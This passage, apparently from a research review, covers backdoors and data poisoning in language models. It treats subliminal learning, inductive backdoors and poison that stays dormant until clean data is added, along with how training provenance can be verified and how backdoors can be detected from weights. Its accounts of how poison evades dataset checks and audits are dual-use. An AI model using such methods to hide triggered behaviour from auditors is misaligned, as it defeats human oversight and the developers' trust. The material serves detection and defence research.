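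Subliminal learning is also sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student with its default system prompt. With that prompt, the student chose wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. It chose them in 19.9% of answers when the system prompt called it ChatGPT, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The default prompt had become a kind of accidental trigger, and an auditor who tested the student without it would have missed most of the change. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect needs an adapter of the right size, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without an adapter in a small Pythia model.

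No single list of numbers contains the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier studies destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. Tang and colleagues found a simpler signal in Pythia, the overall frequencies of the numbers. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. An investigator with clean lists for comparison might notice the skewed frequencies but couldn't tell from them that the trait was a love of cats.

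### Harmless examples that add up to a backdoor

Number lists are unusual in a training set, but *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) used readable examples that look harmless. A model learns an inductive backdoor by generalising from its training examples, instead of memorising a trigger and payload that they contain.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these experiments. In one, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on requests for a species of bird, each answered with one of 208 outdated American bird names from an 1838 book. It then took on the persona of somebody from the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. In another, Betley and colleagues mixed 90 poisoned examples with 3,000 ordinary ones written by the model itself. The model took on a persona only when the trigger was present. After training on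 the 90 examples alone, it also showed the persona without the trigger, which is much easier to notice.

Clarke and colleagues then found cases where poisoned data has almost no effect until somebody adds clean data. A Qwen teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

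The explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without German, so they rule this out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple regression model:

> L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

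L is how much of the teacher's trait the student shows when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c represent training's tendency to leave a model unchanged, as if the dataset had extra examples without the trait, a of them for the task and c for the trigger. c is assumed to be much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt.

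With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. Adding unrelated clean data instead leaves L at 0.03. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not test the model.

The effect does not depend on number lists. In a test where the poisoned examples used old bird names and the clean ones used current names, 600 poisoned examples alone produced the 19th-century persona in at most 10% of answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9% in a Qwen model and 77.3% in a Gemma model. The effect also occurred in a small image classifier.

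This is a problem for anyone who checks a dataset one part at a time. A natural test for a suspicious batch is to train a small model on it. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass that test, and there is nothing wrong with the other 100,000. The poisoned prompts did, however, have a visible feature that the clean ones lacked. When the team removed the names from all the prompts, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings tried. The Qwen student also needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything. The language-model experiments used only two small models, and none involved pretraining.

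### A secret that is nowhere in the corpus

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviour during pretraining to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody else had trained on it. They chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, and put neither sequence in the training data. Instead they added other text, constructed so that training on it would change the weights in a similar direction to training on the secret prompt and response. This text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They then trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch.

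Because the response is drawn at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance that a given response token is among a clean model's 20 most likely predictions is 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of a clean model matching the largest model's result was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

Even an investigator who knew the exact trigger couldn't find it here with a full-text search, because it isn't in the data. But the added text was gibberish, and an ordinary text-quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. A developer who discards low-quality text before pretraining would probably have removed it without suspecting anything. Bouaziz and colleagues think further work could make such text less conspicuous.

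### How much of the dataset has to be poisoned

*Phantom Transfer* reports a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences in its tests. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, not on the number of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite. At a 40% share, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Needing a large share limits an attacker who controls little of the data. Somebody who posts pages for a web crawl to collect could never poison 40% of a pretraining set, but the supplier of a small fine-tuning dataset could easily do so.

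The limit may not apply to backdoors, though, because the researchers measured it for a general preference with no trigger. Without a trigger, every clean example shows normal behavior in the same kind of situation, which counteracts the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result for ordinary subliminal learning, which nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

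Clean training examples don't contradict a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using different amounts of poisoned and clean data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and adding clean data gave no protection. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data made the backdoor stronger.

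### Gaps in the published record

If a single model wrote the whole fine-tuning set, an attacker could compromise that model instead of having to control much of the web. If the model is closed, outsiders can read every answer but can't examine its weights, its training data, or the system prompt it had when it wrote the answers.

Tang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to know what a teacher passes on to a student has to examine the teacher's training data as well as test its behaviour. They gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on documents about how much people love bears. Moving the key statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it reached the student. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but also reduced the transfer.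 If the teacher is closed, only the company that built it can examine its training data.

The need for a shared base model gives some protection, because an open model seldom has the same base as the closed model that wrote its data. But the experiments that found no transfer between different base models mainly used narrow data such as number lists, and *Phantom Transfer* found transfer between unrelated models through ordinary instructions and answers. Some developers also train one model on the output of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues raise the possibility that if one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger for that trait in the new model, and an evaluation that left out that subject would miss it.

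If a dataset consists of web addresses, the content at an address can change after training, so an investigator may download a clean document where the model was trained on a poisoned one. The content can also change after somebody checks the page but before the developer downloads it, so that poison enters a dataset that had passed inspection. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research that found such attacks practical and cheap against Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of links to images. If the developer published a hash of each document with its address, outsiders could tell that a page had changed, but they could recover the original only if somebody had kept a copy.

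Even a complete set of training documents doesn't show the order in which the model saw them. In Tang and colleagues' table, changing only the data order reduced the median rise in preference from 35.3 points to 6.0. Order may also determine whether a backdoor works. *SilentCall* compared four training runs that had the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices, typically including the order of the examples). Their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while their final training losses were almost identical. Clarke and colleagues also found that with very little poison, the backdoor weakened once batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each update) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

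A developer can publish the training order along with the data, but the record can still be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that the published Pythia variants labelled as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train two new models for their comparison.

### What the data can still reveal

All of these results show that reading documents one at a time is not enough. But examining the dataset as a whole can reveal several of the hidden traits, and only someone who has the dataset can do that.

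Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the hidden instruction from the number lists themselves. Their method searches for the system prompt s that makes the answers in the dataset most likely. If x is a question, y the answer in the dataset and p the original model's probability, it minimises the average of

> −log p(y | x, s)

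Hu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, no prompt can fit the data better than the one the teacher had. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the method first trains an artificial prompt made of numbers instead of words. It then uses the model to translate this prompt into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the wording that fits the data best.

The team ran this method 20 times on lists from teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the recovered prompt mentioned the right animal in 18 runs. Seven standard methods for optimising prompts never produced a prompt that mentioned the right animal. The new method worked even on lists that had hardly changed the student, which suggests that the information is in the data whether or not a particular student learns it.

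Hu and colleagues also tested it on pairs of better and worse answers selected to make a model flattering or malicious. For almost every model they trained, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could often identify the trait. Prompts produced from randomly selected pairs almost never revealed the trait.

The method has not been shown to find a backdoor. Every dataset in the main tests had a hidden effect by design. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and a backdoor that affects a small part of the data is unlikely to be that effect. The investigator also needs the weights of a suitable model.

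A language model can also find harmless-looking examples if it knows what they have in common. In *Phantom Transfer*, a small GPT model given a full description of the attack caught every poisoned example in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. Its false positive rate was 0.07% on the Hitler dataset and zero on the dishes dataset. Counting unusual words caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the dishes examples. Investigators rarely start with such a description, but they can try many guesses on a public dataset.

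Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where an example came from, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this. *Phantom Transfer* recommends recording where the data came from, checking the dataset as a whole, and auditing the finished model. It also recommends white-box methods, such as comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which would look for the poison's effect on the model instead of the poison in the data.

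## Can outsiders check that the published data produced the published weights?

Searching a published dataset is only useful if the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a dishonest developer that trains first on its own private data and then on the data it declares. The model would pass a test of whether it had learned from the declared documents. An outsider has to establish that the developer used no other data, which is much harder.

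### Why retraining gives different weights

The bit-by-bit comparison that Malka proposed for xz usually fails for a retrained model because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give the example 10.02 + 13.162813186645508 + 0.2. Rounded to 16 bits, the answer is either 23.390625 or 23.375, depending on the order.

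GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split each sum across thousands of small processors. Different GPU models split it differently, which changes the rounding. The differences start in the last digits and grow over the training run. Srivastava and colleagues could repeatedly get identical weights on one type of GPU with the same software and random seed, but they got a different model on another type. An auditor who retrains on a different type of GPU and gets different weights can't tell whether rounding or an undisclosed training document caused the difference.

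A full rerun is also expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run like that of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that reran all training would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

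### Replaying parts of the run

Repeating only parts of the training takes much less computation. Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular points in the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping these with a record of which examples the model saw between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

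The comparison has to allow for rounding. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's version of the second one, a common measure is

> error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two results, divided by how far the weights moved on average during the segment. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold.

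Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief with only the final weights would have no training history to show, and they argued that inventing one would take at least as much work as training. But later papers showed that people can forge these histories. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the errors that hardware introduces. A developer hiding a backdoor might also be willing to put more work into a forgery than a thief would.

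Even with a perfect comparison, the verifier has to choose the right segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, of which k are tampered with, and the verifier replays m of them at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance of replaying at least one tampered segment is

> P = 1 − C(1000 − k, m) / C(1000, m)

| Segments replayed | 1 tampered | 10 tampered | 100 tampered |
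|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Replaying a tenth of the run is therefore likely to catch widespread tampering but likely to miss a single bad segment. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad segment, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 segments. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over the run, they would affect about 220 segments, and 100 replays would almost certainly include at least one of those. The verifier could still miss the poison, because a few documents may change the weights too little to exceed the threshold.

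### Fixing the data and its order in advance

The developer must not know which segments the verifier will choose, and must not be able to change the record afterwards. It can rule out later changes by publishing a commitment before training, usually the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any document changes the root. The developer needs only about 30 hashes to prove that a document belongs to a dataset of a billion documents.

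Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the model's design and starting weights as well. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end, the developer publishes

> H(H(design) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights))

This proves that the developer had settled on a particular dataset by a particular date, but not that it trained on it. Choi and colleagues connect the two by making the random seed depend on the data:

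> s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives an unrelated seed and so a different order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer is very unlikely to have found another dataset on which honest training would produce the same checkpoints.

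The developer can still try several values of r and keep the run it likes best. Choi and colleagues allow this so that developers can experiment, but it also gives developers some control over the seed, which can affect backdoors. In the *SilentCall* experiments, changing only the seed could make the difference between a weak backdoor and an almost fully reliable one, and theorists have shown that a developer can plant a backdoor through the randomness used in training. A stricter rule would take r from a public random number that nobody could have predicted when the developer published its commitment, such as the next day's lottery result. Once the developer had committed to its checkpoints, a later draw could choose the segments to replay.

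### Testing whether a model has just seen the data

Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every segment without replaying it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they compute

> M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

A high score means the model predicts d better than comparable documents it hasn't seen. The score jumps right after the model trains on d, then slowly falls as the model forgets. If the record is accurate, the documents from each segment should score highest at the first checkpoint after that segment.

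This pattern appeared in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion. Testing 1% of the documents in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training run. Together with replays of suspicious segments, the tests caught every forgery then known from the proof-of-learning literature. The verifier needs the data, code and checkpoints, which is a serious obstacle for a closed model but not for a fully open one.

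The memorisation test can't reveal undisclosed documents, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Replaying the segment can reveal them if there are enough. In one experiment, a replay detected code from GitHub that made up an extra 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used on their largest model contained roughly a sixtieth as many tokens. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

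### Making different machines agree

An auditor who can reproduce the weights exactly needs no threshold for acceptable differences. Srivastava and colleagues came close to a general solution by having the trainer calculate with more digits than necessary and round after each layer. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally a result is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in these close cases and the auditor copies it. For GPT-2, the auditor needed the log only about 20 times per training step.

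The trainer and the auditor can then compare hashes instead of distances. If their final weights differ, they compare the checkpoint halfway through the run, then the one halfway through the half where the runs first diverged, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the disputed segment. A judge with little computing power can rerun that segment to see who is right.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million, and each produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, and the client has to trust at least one auditor. A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the rounding log. The team argues that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of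 their choice this way, but says the risk needs more study.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, the company Gensyn went further and released a 1.61-billion-parameter language model whose pretraining outsiders can repeat exactly, step by step, on their own machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method because it runs a market for computing power and needs to verify work done by machines it doesn't trust, as its *Verde* explains.

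Gensyn removed the differences between machines instead of logging rounding choices. Its software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because manufacturers' own generators give different results.

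The order of the data also must not depend on the hardware. The seed and the dataset determine a single stream of text, which the software cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens and distributes among however many GPUs are available. The GPUs then combine their gradients in a fixed order.

After every step, the system hashed the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's internal numbers. Gensyn published these hashes along with the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor starts from a checkpoint, repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single machine, and compares the resulting hashes with the published ones. If the developer had added even one undisclosed document to a step the auditor repeats, the hashes would not match. The method would also catch an insider who altered the weights between steps without changing the data,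 which searching the dataset could not reveal.

The run used 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Standard software trained the same design about five times as fast on the same machines. Hashing alone took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time. The slowdown limited how much data Gensyn could use, which made the model weaker. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for an OLMo 2 model of similar size trained on ten times as much text.

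Going by the published speeds, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about a day to get from one checkpoint to the next. There are about 810 of these intervals, so 810 people with one H100 each could complete a full audit in about a day, while one person with a single H100 would need almost two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work this way. Someone who replays one step knows only that this step is correct and has to rely on others for the rest. But a single honest auditor can expose a bad step, because anyone who doubts the finding can repeat the replay and get exactly the same numbers.

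Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors who use it depend on Gensyn for the arithmetic unless somebody writes a compatible library. The audit also covers only pretraining. A company that turned OPEN-1B into a chatbot could add a backdoor during fine-tuning, and outsiders could audit that stage the same way only if the company made it reproducible.

### What OPEN-1B means for larger models

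OPEN-1B shows that a training run can be reproduced exactly, but this becomes much harder as models grow. The Llama 3.1 run took about 10,000 times as much computation. At the speed of RepOps, one H100 would need more than 20,000 years to replay it. The weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, so volunteers could not replay a step on an ordinary computer. A fivefold slowdown would also raise the cost of the original run from $60–120 million to $300–600 million.

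Much of that slowdown may be avoidable if auditors have the same hardware as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exactly repeatable training of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s added only 1.6 to 8.2% overhead. Repeatable training is harder when a model is so large that each layer must be split across several GPUs, because the repeatable settings then reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The team thinks custom software could solve this. Even then, only an organisation with a comparable data centre could replay the training, which excludes most outsiders.

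### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography could in principle make replays unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that training on the dataset produced the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) lists three requirements: an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, nobody can produce one without knowing a dataset that yields that model, and the proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or the model. Anyone can check the proof without trusting an auditor. A fully open model doesn't need the secrecy, but a proof that people can check in less than a second would still be useful.

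Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and 0.13 seconds to check the proof. At 882 seconds each, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 training steps would take more than two years, and this estimate doesn't account for OPEN-1B being about 160 times larger than the classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. They also object that existing proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the proofs verify a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did.

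Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves each step of training an adapter, including the gradients and the updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the proving time at about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving 1,000 steps would take about three days. Such a proof could rule out undisclosed data in the fine-tuning stage, but any backdoor already in the base model would remain.

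Liang and colleagues report a much faster result for a 13-billion-parameter model, 131 seconds in total, but their proof covers the model's score on a set of texts, not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the texts, then proves the score. A model with a backdoor would pass unless one of the texts happened to contain the trigger.

For closed models, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a variant called ZkAudit. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask for any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer has to prove that the answer is correct. In principle, auditors could find out how many documents contain a suspected trigger without seeing the dataset. ZkAudit is a long way from practical use, because its proof of training takes 328 seconds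 per step for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a system for verifying the training of the largest models could be ready for a first trial in about three years and add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run and later prove only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Devices controlled by the auditor would record traffic between the machines, so the developer couldn't invent a run. The proposal still has 13 open problems, and it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

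### Training inside attested hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets outsiders confirm remotely which program is running. If the training program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the signed record can link the data to the weights without anyone repeating the training.

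Until recently, this protection was mostly limited to ordinary processors, where full training of large models is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Newer NVIDIA GPUs extend it to their own memory and to the links between them. The processor and the GPU each supply a signed report that an outsider can check, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Training in a protected area is slower than usual, as Srivastava and colleagues note, but it spares the auditor from replaying the training and the developer from computing a cryptographic proof.

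The weakness of attestation is that everybody has to trust the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, and a dishonest developer may have the machines in its own building. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a problem for governments that don't trust those companies. A developer also has to set up attestation before training starts, so the method can't help with existing models.

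### Verified data can still be poisoned

Verified provenance does not show that the data is clean. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents on the web before Gensyn's sources collected their text, every step of OPEN-1B would replay perfectly and the model could still have a backdoor. Its dataset contains 332 million documents, and about 80% of the tokens come from web pages. Gensyn relied on the original collectors' filtering and added only three filters, none of which checks for poisoned documents. They cover educational quality in one source, licence and file size in the code, and empty documents.

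Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove biases, but write that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong for backdoors, because the auditor can be certain which documents to search but still has to find the bad ones, and some hidden traits aren't visible in any single document.

Replaying the training can't show how a poisoned document got into the dataset. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that developers keep a dated log in which later changes are detectable. For pretraining, it would record where each part of the data came from, how the developer collected and filtered it, which version went into which run, and who approved it or granted an exception. An investigator could then trace a poisoned document to its source and to the people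 who let it in. The log can't prevent entries that are false from the start, but if each entry includes the dataset's root hash, an auditor can at least check that the logged version is the one that reproduces the weights.

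## Can a backdoor be read from the weights themselves?

An investigator who can't find the poisoned examples in the training data, or has no data to search, may still have the weights. The weights contain the backdoor even when nobody types the trigger, so in principle the investigator could find it there without guessing the trigger or running a possibly malicious model.

### Why weights do not read like code

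Nobody can read individual weights like lines of code, because most of them are used to process many kinds of text. The same weight may help with grammar, arithmetic and geography, and each of those abilities depends on many weights.

Backdoors are spread out in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reset some layers of a backdoored 32-layer model to their weights from before fine-tuning. The backdoor still worked after Khilar reset any four neighbouring layers, and disabling it required resetting roughly the first eight.

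The position of a weight also means very little. Consider a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

> h₁ = max(0, 2x),  h₂ = max(0, x − 1),  y = 3h₁ − 4h₂

If x is 3, then h₁ is 6, h₂ is 2 and y is 10. Swapping the two hidden units, along with the numbers that lead into and out of them, gives the second row of this table.

| | Weights into the hidden units | Offsets | Weights out of the hidden units | Output for x = 3 |
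|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 3, −4 | 10 |
| Swapped | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −4, 3 | 10 |
| Difference | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −7, 7 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every x, although all six numbers have changed. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer of a real language model has thousands of units. An investigator therefore can't keep a list of suspicious positions to check, or compare two separately trained models number by number. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the order of its base model's units, so comparing those two makes sense.

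Guessing the trigger is not a realistic alternative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token phrases is

> 50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

A machine that tested a million phrases a second would need about ten billion years to try them all, and it would also have to recognise the payload. Some searches use gradients to move towards promising phrases, but in a competition Khilar cites, they reached a recall of about 0.16 on a Pythia model, comparable to picking sentences at random. If an investigator can score single tokens from the weights, there are only 50,000 candidates, and finding one word of the trigger may be enough to start from.

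### Classifiers trained on poisoned models

Researchers can avoid having to interpret weights themselves by training a classifier to recognise poisoned ones. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, supported this approach in TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020. It gave competing teams collections of models labelled clean or poisoned, then tested their detectors on models they hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector that computed statistics from each model's weights and fed them to a classifier. The report measures performance by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector's AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, language processing and game-like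 tasks. It was 0.75 on models that find objects in pictures and 0.72 in the last malware round. In six of the rounds, the detector processed all the models in under an hour.

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small model needs a few large changes to hold a backdoor, while a large one can combine many small changes that are harder to see. They warn that other factors vary too. A larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples, and some designs show backdoors more clearly than others. Overall, they conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones. As models grew, teams had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the payload and takes much more computing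 power.

One of the programme's detectors, which Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, shows the need for examples. They trained it on 120 to 288 labelled models per TrojAI round, divided among two to nine model designs. On one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified poisoned models no better than chance, even though a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each block of weights separately reached 64% accuracy, though Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why it worked.

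Their final detector used individual weights, and its performance depended on the order of the hidden units. On models trained from different random starting weights, the detector sometimes barely beat chance. Sorting the weights in each block by size, which discards their positions, dramatically improved its performance on these models. On models fine-tuned from the same base model, sorting made it slightly worse.

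In some backdoored image classifiers, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen label are visibly shifted compared with those for other labels. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same shift in nine language models that detected bugs or duplicated code. They found none, even when they trained only the final layer, so that all the changes had to be in that layer. They suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights, and that triggers such as a harmless line of code require smaller changes to the weights than an image filter does.

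Building a labelled collection for a large language model would mean fine-tuning the model over a hundred times and poisoning many of the copies, in the hope that the real attacker did something similar. It is easier to examine what fine-tuning changed in the weights than to learn from examples.

### Subtracting the base model

If an investigator trusts the base model, the natural first step is to subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. For each matrix of weights W, the weight difference is

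> ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

This contains everything that fine-tuning changed in the matrix. Most of it usually has to do with ordinary tasks, so the investigator needs to break it into parts. The standard method is singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum:

> ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a rule: if the input resembles v, add u to the output, with strength σ. The vectors u and v are called singular vectors, and the terms are in order of strength. Suppose a very small weight difference is

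> ΔW = [0 3; 0 4]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. An input (a, b) then adds (3b, 4b) to the output. This is a single rule with v = (0, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. Fine-tuning has taught the matrix to respond to the second input number by pushing the output in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

An investigator can translate a direction like this into words. To pick its next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final internal vector, number by number, with the token's stored vector and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to be picked. The investigator can score every token against u in the same way. If the vector for "hate" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "table" is (0.8, −0.6), they score 1 and 0, so "hate" is at the top of the list and may be part of the payload. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the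 rule unchanged, so the investigator has to check both ends of the list.

Which matrices to examine depends on what the investigator hopes to find. Each layer reads from a running vector that passes through the whole model, and adds its own result to that vector. Changes in the matrices that write to the vector may reveal the payload. Changes in the matrices that read from it may reveal the trigger, for a reason that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) set out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. At each position p in the training text, training changes a reading matrix by a multiple of

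> gₚhₚᵀ

where hₚ is the vector the matrix was reading and gₚ is the error signal. The trigger determines the right answer in every poisoned example, so its vector should leave a strong mark.

### A classifier for adapters

An adapter is already a weight difference, because the base weights stay as they were. It is also cheap to train, which makes a labelled collection affordable. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Attention is the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. One of the five numbers is the share of the strongest direction,

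> E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

and the others measure the strength of that direction, the overall size of the change, how evenly the directions share it, and how extreme its largest entries are. The team reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the change in a few directions. This is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for the gradients of single poisoned examples, though a finished adapter combines the effects of thousands of examples.

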